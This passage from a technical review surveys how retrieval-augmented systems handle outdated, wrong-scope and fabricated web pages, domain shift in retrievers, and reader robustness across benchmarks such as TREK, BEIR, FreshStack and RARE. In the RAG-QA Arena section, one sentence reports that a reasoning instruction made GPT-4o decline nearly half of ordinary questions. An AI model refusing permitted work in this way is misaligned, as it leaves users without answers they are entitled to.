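Preferring the newest page fails as a shortcut on the web, because that page may concern a different country, category or period. An article from this week about the best-selling car in the United States doesn't replace last month's worldwide figures. A site can also put today's date on an old story.

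Models don't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to them. On HoH, readers lost many points when the prompt included a single outdated passage, even though it also gave the dates. A high score on such a test is therefore hard to interpret, though a low score still shows a weakness.

### Pages that are new and wrong

TREKBench-Ctrl uses the same 144 questions with four kinds of misleading page:

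- Outdated pages are real pages from before the gold page that support an earlier answer.
- Wrong-scope pages are real pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. The researchers preferred pages newer than the gold page.
- Republished pages are old pages with a new date and an invented web address. Their claims are unchanged.
- Fabricated pages are copies of the gold page in which GPT-5.4 changed a name or number so that the page supports a wrong answer.

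The models received the gold pages alone or with up to 20 misleading ones. In the hardest mixes, about half of the misleading pages were republished or fabricated, with addresses such as totally-real-news.info. The prompt included either every page's address or none.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
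| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and wrong-scope pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With all four kinds, addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| With all four kinds, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4 mini lost 6.3 points when all the misleading pages were outdated and 36.8 points in the hardest mix. Each condition had a similar number of pages, so page count doesn't explain the difference. In separate runs on the 64 SealQA questions, neither the number of outdated pages (5 to 20) nor the position of the gold page had a clear effect on the same model.

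Hu and colleagues conclude that tests with only outdated pages greatly underestimate how hard the task is. Their evidence is strongest for the invented pages. Replacing half the outdated pages with real wrong-scope pages lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another 9 points but Qwen3.8's by only about 2. The results also don't separate republished pages from fabricated ones, so they don't show how much harm an old claim with a new date does by itself.

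The hardest condition may sometimes be unfair, because a fabricated page has nearly the same text as the gold page and the same date. With the URLs hidden, a careful reader may have no good reason to prefer the true version. Two people checked 30 questions and could always identify the right answer, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the other questions may be ambiguous.

Even when given only the gold pages, the models got about a third of the questions wrong. Some of these errors must come from the answer key, because the researchers kept its known mistakes. They also left out larger models such as GPT-5.4, since testing one could cost nearly $900, so it is unclear how much better the strongest models would do.

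### Dates, addresses and remedies

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers swapped labels between pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped dates between the gold and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped web addresses between the gold pages and the republished and fabricated ones.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge pages by surface features rather than content. That conclusion is too harsh for dates. The prompt warns that the documents will conflict and instructs the model to find the latest valid value "using the document dates", so a model that follows it should answer wrongly when the dates are false. The instruction may also have limited the losses from outdated pages and increased those from republished ones. The prompt doesn't mention web addresses, so the second swap is better evidence of what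 models do without instructions, though it is reasonable to distrust a page from totally-real-news.info.

The researchers also tested three remedies. The first reranks the pages and keeps the top ten. It multiplies each page's relevance score by a weight based on its age:

weight = 2^(−(d/365)²)

Here d is the number of days between the page's date and the end of the year in question. A page from one year earlier has a weight of 1/2, and one from two years earlier 1/16. The second remedy has the model select the useful, current and trustworthy pages before it answers. The third has it list the answer each page supports and then compare the answers.

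| Method, all four kinds of page | GPT-5.4 mini, addresses shown | GPT-5.4 mini, hidden | Qwen3.8 27B, addresses shown | Qwen3.8 27B, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 43.1% | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% |
| Rerank by relevance and date | 40.3% | 33.3% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| Select pages first | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| Compare candidate answers | 35.4% | 34.7% | 42.4% | 35.4% |

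Selecting pages first was the only method that helped consistently, but both models still scored at least 11 points lower than with the gold pages alone. Reranking has a weakness here because it gives republished pages a high weight for their recent dates. With only outdated pages, no method improved either model's score much, and selection lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 2 points.

Part of the benefit of selection may come from its prompt, which includes an instruction to remove untrustworthy information. The prompt for answering directly has no such instruction. For GLM-4.7 Flash, the paper reports two conflicting scores for selection with addresses shown, 19.8% and 41.4%. The model scored 34.8% when it answered directly, so selection either lowered its score by 15 points or raised it by 6.6.

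### Conflicts in ordinary search results

TREK's mixes don't show how often such pages turn up in practice. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues at Google (2025) collected real search results for 458 questions, about nine each, and had experts judge whether the results disagreed and why. Outdated information caused the conflict for 62 questions, and misinformation for only 5. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches. But the counts suggest that TREK's tests with outdated and wrong-scope pages are closer to everyday searching than its tests with fabrications.

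Cattan and colleagues also judged how models handled each kind of conflict. If some sources are outdated, a response should give the newest information, and it may mention older figures if it identifies them as old. For a question about how many people have been on the International Space Station, a good response gives 279 as of March 2024 and adds that the total was 258 in May 2022. A poor one gives the 2022 figure and adds that other sources report over 260, as if the sources disagreed about the same moment.

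Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in its reasoning mode in 2025, responded appropriately to 74.2% of the questions with outdated or false sources. Telling it which kind of conflict to expect raised this to 80.3%. The same hint raised its score on questions where sources held different opinions from 36.2% to 87.9%. Failure to recognise the kind of conflict therefore explained only a small part of the model's errors with outdated sources. The model often hedged or listed several answers when it should have committed to one.

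A model can cite a source without using it properly. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a test in which models checked fact sheets that contained an outdated line. When the models judged the sheet correctly, 7 of 485 citations (1.4%) were unfaithful to the source, compared with 53 of 91 (58%) when they missed the outdated line or approved the sheet.

### Is retrieval or reasoning the bottleneck?

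Hu and colleagues contrast their results with a study that found more failures in retrieval. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, classified 3,131 wrong answers from systems that search in several steps:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A good query did not find the evidence | 1,633 | 52% |
| A misdirected query | 702 | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning from sufficient evidence | 420 | 13% |
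| A right answer in the wrong form | 376 | 12% |

The evidence was therefore missing in about 75% of the failures, compared with 28% and 23% for the two systems in TREK. Jiao and colleagues recorded only the earliest error in each case, so they missed reasoning errors that followed a failed search. Applying the same rule to TREK would leave its shares of search failures at 28% and 23%, so the rule doesn't explain the gap.

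Differences in the systems and questions are a better explanation. Jiao and colleagues used small models, mainly with 8 billion parameters, and gave them five passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If one search missed the right article, the model had few other places to find the fact. TREK's two best systems could search the whole web with a strong search tool, and the same news often appears on many pages. The Wikipedia questions are also mostly about settled facts, so fewer old versions can distract a model that has found the evidence.

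The errors an agent makes also vary with how much it searches. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes 22.8% of failures across eight search agents to evidence they never retrieved. The share was 29% to 33% for agents that searched little and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. The heavy searchers made more errors later on, such as dropping a correct candidate or ignoring part of the question. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), missing evidence accounted for a larger share, 52% to 64% of errors in five of six agents. All six used the same retriever, and the paper attributes the missing evidence to their queries rather than the retriever.

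Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning models can ignore irrelevant documents. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models two useful documents and 16 distractors. When Qwen3 8B reasoned at length before answering, it did as well as with the two useful documents alone. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason in this way, fell from 40.5% to an average of 23.3% on questions about Wikipedia articles.

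That result comes from one small reasoning model and two question sets, one based on Wikipedia and the other on the fictional news of NeoQA. The distractors were related to the questions, but the researchers didn't choose them to support an outdated answer. Ignoring a document about something else is easier than rejecting one that answers the question with last year's fact, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

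Other tests show that reasoning models are not generally robust, even without outdated pages. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added text that a language model had written to resemble useful evidence without helping to answer the question. Hu and colleagues describe the effect on SealQA as a drop of only about 1%, but that is roughly true only of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | SealQA, clean | SealQA, misleading text | MultihopRAG, clean | MultihopRAG, misleading text |
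|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4% | 41.4% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4% | 37.6% | 77.0% | 72.4% |

The pattern reversed on MultihopRAG, a set of questions that each require several news articles. Gemini lost 51 points, and the other two models lost 5 to 7. A model's resistance to distraction on one set of questions poorly predicts its resistance on another.

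Real search results can pose the same difficulty as TREK's wrong-scope pages. Wang and colleagues point out that results for financial questions can mix old and current values, different reporting periods and different definitions of the same measure, so finding a relevant page isn't enough. TREK doesn't show how well the newest models handle this, because it includes no GPT model newer than GPT-5.4 and no Claude model newer than version 4.6.

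## Searching in an unfamiliar domain

A retriever can miss the right document even when the corpus is up to date. Developers train retrievers on questions paired with matching passages, and their rankings often get worse when new questions or documents don't resemble the training examples.

### What can change

Many retrievers learn from MS MARCO, a collection of short questions that people typed into a search engine, matched with web passages that answer them. The average question has six words and the average passage has 56. A new domain can differ from this collection in four ways:

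- The vocabulary may be unfamiliar. Wei, Han and Yang, in *Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval*, report that general embedding models lose effectiveness on private company data, which often contain specialised terms.
- The documents may be tweets of 14 words, news articles of 600 words or files of program code.
- The questions may consist of a few keywords, or of a page of text with an error message pasted into it.
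- Relevance may mean something else. A web passage is relevant if it answers the question, but a debater may want a counterargument to a claim, and a programmer may want the file that needs a change.

*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question that combines all four. A user of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, asked about an "ImportError with UnstructuredPDFLoader in LangChain". LangChain is a toolkit for building applications around language models. One relevant document is the code of a related component, UnstructuredURLLoader.

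A retriever trained on web questions learns to match everyday wording with short explanations. The component's name may not appear in its training data, so the retriever could easily rank a general page about opening PDF files above the code. Keyword search can find the exact name, but it normally treats "UnstructuredPDFLoader" and "UnstructuredURLLoader" as unrelated words. According to HAKARI-Bench's *NanoRTEB / NanoFreshStack*, combining keyword and embedding search gives the best overall results on such questions.

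### Training on one collection, testing on others

Evaluators measure domain shift with a zero-shot design. They take a retriever trained on one collection and run it on others without further training. Most organisations also use retrievers this way, because labelling thousands of question-document pairs is expensive.

Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search*, give the example of a hospital with a small, specialised collection and no labels. The hospital wants to know whether a new retriever that beat others on MS MARCO will also do well on local documents. The researchers found that scores on the training collection don't reliably identify the best retriever for a new collection. Methods adapted from computer vision for choosing without labels weren't effective either.

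Most of these tests report nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which scores the first ten results. Each document has a gain, which is zero if it is irrelevant and larger the more relevant it is. *DecisionRank* (2026) gives the usual formula, where r is the rank:

- DCG@10 = sum of gain ÷ log₂(r + 1) over the first ten results
- nDCG@10 = DCG@10 ÷ DCG@10 of the ideal ranking

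Suppose a corpus holds one highly relevant document with a gain of 2 and two partly relevant ones with a gain of 1 each. A retriever ranks one partly relevant document first and the highly relevant one third, and misses the other partly relevant one. This ranking's DCG is 1/log₂2 + 2/log₂4 = 1 + 1 = 2. The ideal order gives 2/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 2 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 3.13, so nDCG@10 is 2/3.13, or 0.64. Swapping the two documents that the retriever found would raise the score to 0.80.

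### Keyword search was hard to beat in 2021

Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, ran ten search systems on 18 datasets. The datasets cover nine tasks, including biomedical search, fact-checking, and finding duplicate questions. The researchers also reported results on MS MARCO, the training collection for most of the neural systems. This table shows six of the ten, with averages calculated from the individual scores:

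| System | nDCG@10 on MS MARCO | Average on 18 other datasets | Datasets where it beat BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.423 | – |
| DPR | 0.177 | 0.237 | 1 |
| ANCE | 0.388 | 0.389 | 4 |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | 0.415 | 8 |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | 0.431 | 9 |
| BM25 with a reranker | 0.413 | 0.476 | 16 |

DPR, ANCE and TAS-B are retrievers that represent each text with a single embedding. ANCE and TAS-B, which were trained on MS MARCO, beat BM25 there by at least 0.16, but their average scores on other datasets were slightly lower than BM25's. DPR was trained on other question sets, and the only dataset where it beat BM25 was one of them.

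ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for each token, and the reranker processes the question and document together. Both methods compare the texts in finer detail, which probably helps when the subject is new. However, each took at least 350 milliseconds per question on a graphics processor, while the three simpler retrievers took 20 or less.

Some of the neural systems' losses to BM25 had little to do with subject matter. On Touché-2020, a set of questions about controversial topics, TAS-B scored 0.162 and BM25 scored 0.367. TAS-B's top results had a median length of 14 words, compared with 89 for ANCE's. Thakur and colleagues traced this bias toward short texts to how TAS-B was trained. The neural systems also process only the first 512 word pieces of each document, which cuts off the end of a typical news article.

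To adapt TAS-B to each dataset, the researchers had a language model write up to five questions for each document, then trained the retriever on these question-document pairs. Scores rose from 0.481 to 0.619 on research papers about COVID-19 and from 0.314 to 0.347 on duplicate questions from technical forums, but fell from 0.463 to 0.358 on general questions answered from Wikipedia. Training on generated questions can evidently make a retriever worse when its original training already suited the task.

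Part of BM25's advantage also came from the labels. Nobody can judge every document in a large corpus, so assessors usually judge only those that earlier systems found, and the benchmark counts all others as irrelevant. On the COVID-19 set, assessors had never seen 6.4% of BM25's top ten results, compared with 14.4% for ANCE and 31.8% for TAS-B. Thakur and colleagues judged these unjudged documents without knowing which system had found them. BM25's score then rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, while ANCE's rose from 0.654 to 0.735. TAS-B gained almost as much as ANCE but still trailed BM25, so missing labels don't explain all the failures.

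### Retrievers built on large language models

Newer retrievers start from much larger language models, and they now beat BM25 on BEIR. *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Dense Retrieval with Query Likelihood Modeling* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-QL, a retriever based on Llama 2 7B (2023) and trained on MS MARCO alone. The model first learns to write the question that a passage answers, with access to the passage only through a single token at the end. It must therefore compress the passage's meaning into that token, which later supplies the embedding. The model then undergoes ordinary retriever training, which moves questions closer to matching passages and away from others.

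LLM-QL averaged 0.542 on 14 BEIR datasets, compared with 0.429 for BM25 and 0.393 for a retriever based on BERT, a much smaller and older language model. LLM2Vec, another retriever built on Llama 2 7B, averaged 0.538, so most of the gain seems to come from the larger model rather than LLM-QL's extra training stage.

The 0.542 and the best MS MARCO result also come from different versions of LLM-QL. In the first stage of training, Zhang and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights in one version and only a small added set in the other. The first version did better on MS MARCO but averaged only 0.526 on BEIR, compared with 0.542 for the second. Choosing between them by their scores on the training collection would have selected the worse retriever for new domains, as Khramtsova and colleagues had warned.

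BM25 still scored higher on Touché-2020, with 0.442 against 0.370, so a change in what counts as relevant can be difficult. *CORE-Bench* (2026) is a newer example from programming. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong open retriever from 2025, scored 0.717 on the benchmark's first level but only 0.203 on the second, which asks for the code that has to be edited. Training on similar tasks raised the second score to 0.328 and lowered the first to 0.630. The two levels may also differ in difficulty, so the size of the drop isn't a clean measure of domain shift.

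### Is BEIR still unseen?

A BEIR score measures performance in new domains only if the retriever hasn't trained on those domains, and many newer retrievers have. BEIR's test questions are public, and several of its datasets come with training questions of the same kind. *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers* (2026) lists 803,124 labelled pairs from seven such training sets. About 499,000 come from MS MARCO, and the other 304,000 from six of BEIR's 18 test collections.

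A retriever that learns from these pairs hasn't necessarily seen the test questions, but the style of the questions and the subject are no longer new to it. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how they handle this problem on MTEB, a large leaderboard for embedding models that includes many BEIR datasets. They ask developers to disclose their training data and calculate a zero-shot score:

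z = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training ÷ all benchmark datasets)

A retriever trained on all six of the BEIR datasets above would score 1 − 6/18, or 67%. The measure is coarse because it would count Climate-FEVER as unseen for a retriever trained on FEVER, although both datasets use nearly the same 5.4 million Wikipedia documents.

Chung and colleagues report that the top models on MTEB's older English leaderboard owed their scores to training on benchmark tasks. The maintainers first hid every model known to have done so. Users objected that this punished developers for being honest about their data, so the leaderboard now shows the score instead. According to *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025), the newer version of MTEB's English retrieval test leaves out MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers so often train on them.

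Researchers use "out-of-domain" in different senses. In *DecisionRank*, it means only that the test data were not used in the paper's own final training stage. LLM-QL meets a stricter standard, since its labelled pairs all came from MS MARCO. But Llama 2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, which may well have included BEIR documents. LLM-QL's score of 0.542 is therefore good evidence that a retriever can handle new tasks without labelled examples from those tasks, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar text.

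BEIR has another weakness as a test of search. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) criticises it for including tasks such as predicting citations, which are not strictly retrieval.

Private test sets are one possible solution. InfoQ (2025) reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had introduced RTEB, a benchmark with both open and private datasets. By July 2026, however, MTEB had temporarily removed the column of private results from its *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard.

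### New topics from Stack Overflow

Another solution is to build the test from subjects too recent to appear in older training data. Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FreshStack*, did this with programmers' questions. They chose five topics that became active on Stack Overflow from 2023 onward:

| Topic | Use | Questions | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Language-model applications | 203 | 49,514 |
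| Yolo v7 and v8 | Image recognition | 57 | 27,207 |
| Laravel 10 and 11 | Web servers | 184 | 52,351 |
| Angular 16, 17 and 18 | Web pages | 129 | 117,288 |
| Godot 4 | Games | 99 | 25,482 |

Real users asked the questions between January 2023 and June 2024, and each question has an answer that the asker accepted. The questions average 350 to 500 tokens, depending on the topic, and often include code. The documents come from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and documentation. For each topic, the researchers combined 4 to 10 projects and split the files into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens.

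A long question may have several parts, so a single yes-or-no judgement of a document would be unreliable. The researchers instead judged documents against small units of the answer:

1. GPT-4o split each question and its accepted answer into three or four essential facts, called nuggets.
2. Several search methods collected candidate documents. Some used only the question, while others used the accepted answer or its nuggets.
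3. GPT-4o decided, for each candidate, which nuggets it supported. A document is relevant if it supports at least one.
4. The researchers removed questions with any nugget that no candidate supported.

The last step removed many questions, including some that might have been answerable with a better search, so the final set probably favours questions whose evidence is easier to find.

An expert in machine learning checked the labels for 60 LangChain questions. About 90% of the nuggets were neither minor nor repetitive. In a sample of 60 documents that GPT-4o had marked as supporting a nugget, 72% were relevant, 12% were partly relevant and 17% were not relevant. The expert didn't check the documents GPT-4o had rejected, so the number of relevant ones it missed is unknown.

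FreshStack's main measure, α-nDCG@10, works like nDCG but gives less credit to a document that repeats nuggets already supported higher in the ranking. Coverage@20 is the share of nuggets that the first 20 documents support, and Recall@50 is the share of relevant documents among the first 50 results. A later poster by Thakur, Lin and colleagues gives these averages over the five topics:

| Search | α-nDCG@10 | Coverage@20 | Recall@50 |
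|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.162 |
| BM25 | 0.218 | 0.448 | 0.316 |
| E5 Mistral 7B | 0.255 | 0.553 | 0.397 |
| Voyage Large 2 | 0.289 | 0.589 | 0.438 |
| Four retrievers combined | 0.343 | 0.669 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.365 | 0.689 | 0.525 |
| Four combined, given the nuggets | 0.541 | 0.868 | 0.755 |

The last row shows a search that was given the answer's essential facts, or nuggets. The researchers use it as an upper baseline, although a perfect ranking would score higher. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached about two-thirds of that baseline on the main measure, and almost a third of the nuggets had no support in its first 20 documents. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the search with the nuggets helped determine which documents GPT-4o judged and Qwen3 did not. Some of the relevant documents Qwen3 found may therefore have no label and count as irrelevant.

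CodeRankEmbed, a retriever specialised in code, did worst of all the systems. Specialising in code apparently isn't enough when a question mixes code with prose and error messages.

Much of the difficulty comes from how users phrase their questions. When the researchers searched with the nuggets instead of the question, BM25's average α-nDCG@10 rose from 0.218 to 0.488, and BM25 beat each of the other three original retrievers on every topic. E5 Mistral's average rose only from 0.255 to 0.337. The words in the answer closely match those in the documentation, but a user who is stuck doesn't yet know them.

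Reranking didn't reliably help either. A commercial reranker applied to the four combined retrievers raised α-nDCG@10 on LangChain, Yolo and Godot, but lowered it from 0.426 to 0.319 on Laravel and from 0.385 to 0.318 on Angular. The researchers suspect that the reranker handles some programming languages, such as Python, better than others.

More recent systems haven't clearly closed the gap. *QReason* (September 2026) has a language model reason about the question before it reranks the first 100 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It averaged 0.336 nDCG@10, almost the same as ReasonRank, an earlier reasoning reranker. These scores can't be compared directly with the α-nDCG@10 scores above.

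### Time and domain together

FreshStack tests time and domain at once because its topics are both technical and recent. A retriever trained mainly on older text must handle both specialised writing and names that didn't exist when its training data were collected. The design can't separate the two effects. To do that, researchers would need comparable questions about older software, such as earlier versions of Laravel.

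FreshStack also tests a different effect of time from the benchmarks built on changing facts. Those benchmarks test whether a system can choose between old and new versions, such as the amended regulations in TimelyQABench. FreshStack's corpus contains one copy of each project, and its labels record whether a document supports a nugget, not whether the advice fits the user's version of the software.

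The topics won't stay new to models. GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, the month of the last questions, and on their poster the researchers attribute the model's strong answers without documents to this recent cutoff. They expect contamination to become a problem again and plan to add new domains, but in July 2026 FreshStack's leaderboard still listed the same five topics.

Kuissi and colleagues examined what happens when the documents change but the questions stay the same. They rebuilt the LangChain corpus from copies of ten projects dated October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain project shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. Its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%, while related projects such as LlamaIndex supplied more. For a question about UnstructuredPDFLoader, LangChain supplied 11 of the 12 relevant documents in 2024. A year later,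 the same question had 26 relevant documents from six projects.

Despite these changes, the 2025 corpus still supported all but one of the 640 nuggets. The ranking of 14 retrievers was also fairly stable. Only one pair changed places by Recall@50, and about 7 of the 91 pairs did by α-nDCG@10. Most scores on the main measure fell slightly. BM25 dropped from 0.228 to 0.187, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 0.503 to 0.480.

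The choice of judge and candidate documents can affect scores more than a year of changes to the corpus. Kuissi and colleagues used Cohere's Command A as the judge instead of GPT-4o and collected candidates with a different mix of retrievers. E5 Mistral scored 0.464 on their 2024 corpus and 0.434 on the corpus from a year later, compared with 0.304 on the original LangChain set. FreshStack scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same labels.

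The 2025 result also doesn't show that the old answers still work. The nuggets come from answers accepted in 2023 and 2024, and the judge checked only whether a document supported them. If LangChain has since replaced a command, a page that still recommends the old one counts as relevant, so a retriever could score well on the 2025 corpus by finding stale evidence.

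## Answering in an unfamiliar domain

A reader model can answer incorrectly even when the system retrieves the right passage. It may misinterpret a specialist term, overlook an exception or combine two reports incorrectly, and these errors are more likely in a field its training barely covered. It may also have learned habits from one kind of question that don't suit another.

### Separating the reader from the retriever

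Evaluators use three designs to find out which component fails in a new domain. In the first, every reader receives the same passages from one retriever. Differences in performance between readers then come from the readers themselves, but differences between domains may still come from retrieval. In the second, the evaluator puts a passage with the answer into the prompt, which rules out a retrieval failure. In the third, the evaluator runs the full system in each domain and, ideally, scores retrieval and the answer separately.

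In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) scored the retriever and the reader on documents about military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. A language model wrote questions from randomly chosen passages. The retriever got credit if the original passage was among its top results, and a judge model graded the reader's answer. No embedding model, reader or group of settings was best in all three fields. By default, passages were 800 tokens long and neighbouring passages shared 400 tokens, so a retriever could return a neighbour that also contained the answer and get no credit.

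### A harder domain or a worse model

These designs can locate a failure, but they don't show that the new domain caused it. The questions there may simply be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two explanations with two measures:

- source drop = score in the training domain − score in the new domain
- target drop = score of a model trained in the new domain − score of the model trained elsewhere, both tested in the new domain

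Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on both B and C:

| Test domain | Model trained on A | Model trained on the test domain | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The source drop is 15 points on both B and C. But a model trained on B would score only 5 points higher on B than the model trained on A, so the other 10 points come from B being harder than A. On C, the model trained on A beats the one trained on C, so there is no sign that the shift did any harm.

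Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts with 21 models on seven language tasks, including question answering but not search. A large source drop, meaning a large fall in performance from the original domain to the new one, often occurred because the new domain was harder. Models fine-tuned for a task did best in the domain they were trained on, while general language models that saw only a few examples often did better in other domains.

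A model can even score higher outside its training domain than within it. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) introduces LegalSearch-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to search for legal information. It averaged 55.9 on seven tasks of the kinds it had trained on and 63.7 on six professional exams it had not trained on. The average for DeepPlanner, a research agent without this legal training, rose more, from 39.2 to 53.9, so the exams were probably easier or scored more generously.

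LegalSearch-R1's lead over DeepPlanner shrank from 16.7 points to 9.8. Part of the original lead came from reciting statutes, a task where LegalSearch-R1 had its own statute search and beat every research agent by more than 42 points. Without that task, the original lead would have been at most 12.5 points, so LegalSearch-R1's training seems to have transferred fairly well.

### Long answers in seven domains

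In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed retriever to compare readers in seven domains. Their dataset has about 26,000 questions, 16,000 of them for testing. Most come from web searches and online forums, and the biomedical ones come from BioASQ, an expert-written set.

Outside biomedicine, paid annotators wrote each reference answer by combining extracts from all the relevant documents into one paragraph. For a question about why a company should go public, they merged three forum posts into an answer about raising money, making shares easy to trade and rewarding employees. About 65% of the answers use two or more documents.

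A judge model compared each reader's answer with the human one and chose the better or declared a tie, giving most weight to truthfulness. In a check on 700 questions, people preferred an earlier GPT-4 model's answer 29.9% of the time, and the judge preferred it 32.0% of the time. The judge and the people agreed only moderately on individual questions (Cohen's kappa 0.44).

The best result was GPT-4o's with ten passages per question, when the judge preferred its answer in 41.3% of comparisons. With five passages, the share was 36.9%, and it varied widely by domain:

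| Domain | GPT-4o preferred | GPT-4 Turbo preferred | Mixtral 8x22B preferred | Words in human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 52.9% | 36.0% | 37.0% | 30 |
| Science | 42.8% | 42.6% | 45.0% | 92 |
| Recreation | 40.4% | 36.7% | 34.4% | 60 |
| Finance | 38.4% | 40.6% | 44.1% | 69 |
| Technology | 35.6% | 36.6% | 33.9% | 100 |
| Writing | 28.4% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 88 |
| Lifestyle | 25.1% | 23.2% | 21.3% | 100 |

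All three models did worst on lifestyle and writing, where the questions need the least technical knowledge. One reason may be that the measure depends on the human answer as well as the model's. A 100-word human answer that draws on several forum posts is hard to beat on completeness, whereas the biomedical answers are short and didn't come from the same annotators. Length doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the human answers on science were nearly as long as those on lifestyle.

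The retriever is another possible cause. Doubling the passages from five to ten raised GPT-4 Turbo's share by 8.7 points in finance but only 4.3 in lifestyle, so the first five probably missed more of the useful evidence in finance than in lifestyle. Han and colleagues have no reader trained in each domain for comparison, so their results can be used to rank readers within a domain but not to measure how much unfamiliarity hurts any reader's performance. The comparison of the 317 reversals by subject had the same limitation.

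GPT-4o's 17-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo in biomedicine may partly reflect its prompt, which was the only one without an instruction to reason first. The instruction was left out because it had made GPT-4o decline nearly half the questions.

### Changing the question, the document and the search

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines perfect documents with real search results. Its 48,322 questions come from recent annual reports of large US companies, OECD surveys of national economies, and reports on US housing programmes. These sources are time-sensitive, and the researchers can generate new questions as new reports appear. However, the test doesn't compare old and new versions of a fact, so it doesn't measure the effect of stale evidence.

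GPT-4.1 extracted subject-relation-object facts from passages of about 600 tokens, and a program linked facts that share a name or concept. Single-hop questions use one fact, such as Luxembourg's inflation rate in 2023, and multi-hop questions combine facts from different passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed questions it rated as unclear, unnatural or wrong.

Some multi-hop questions may be easier than intended. The example used to teach GPT-4.1 to write them is a question about which forward-looking tax trajectory would cut the main cause of transport emissions. The answer is "forward-looking fuel-tax trajectory", most of which already appears in the question.

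The researchers then varied both inputs:

- **Question:** the original, one with altered characters, one with altered words, one with different grammar and one with irrelevant information added.
- **Documents:** the original passage, a version translated into another language and back, a version without the answer, and the top three results from each of three retrievers.

If each retriever's results count as one set, there are six sets of documents. With five versions of the question, that makes 30 combinations. The overall robustness score averages over all of them:

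robustness = (1 / (|Q| × |D|)) × Σ f(q, d)

|Q| and |D| are the numbers of question versions and document sets. The function f is 1 if the reader responds as it should and 0 otherwise. A reader that knows the answer without documents must give it in every condition. Any other reader must answer correctly if the documents contain the answer and otherwise say that the information is missing.

Three narrower scores each vary one thing. The question score changes the question and keeps the original passage. The other two keep the original question, but the document score changes the passage and the retrieval score uses only the search results.

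| Reader | Overall | Question changed | Document changed | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.542 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.542 | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.422 | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |

Zeng and colleagues call changed documents the weak point of every model, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with search results. The document score is also flawed because the prompt told readers to answer strictly from the documents and to return "no such info" if the documents were unrelated to the question. A reader that could answer without the documents, but followed this instruction when they lacked the answer, would count as a failure. GPT-4.1's low document score may partly be due to following the prompt.

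Robustness was highest on the financial reports and lowest on the economic surveys. The researchers suggest this is because company filings use standard terms and figures, while economic surveys describe complicated causes in more varied language. That is plausible, but the domains also have different questions and corpora, and the study includes no reader trained on economics. The scores could be lower because the economics questions were harder or less clear.

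Readers also did worse on multi-hop than on single-hop questions in most conditions, and the gap was larger for small models. The number of steps is a likely cause, but multi-hop questions also require the search to find more passages. A fairer comparison would use the same facts in two single-hop questions and in one multi-hop question that combines them.

### Search agents trained on Wikipedia

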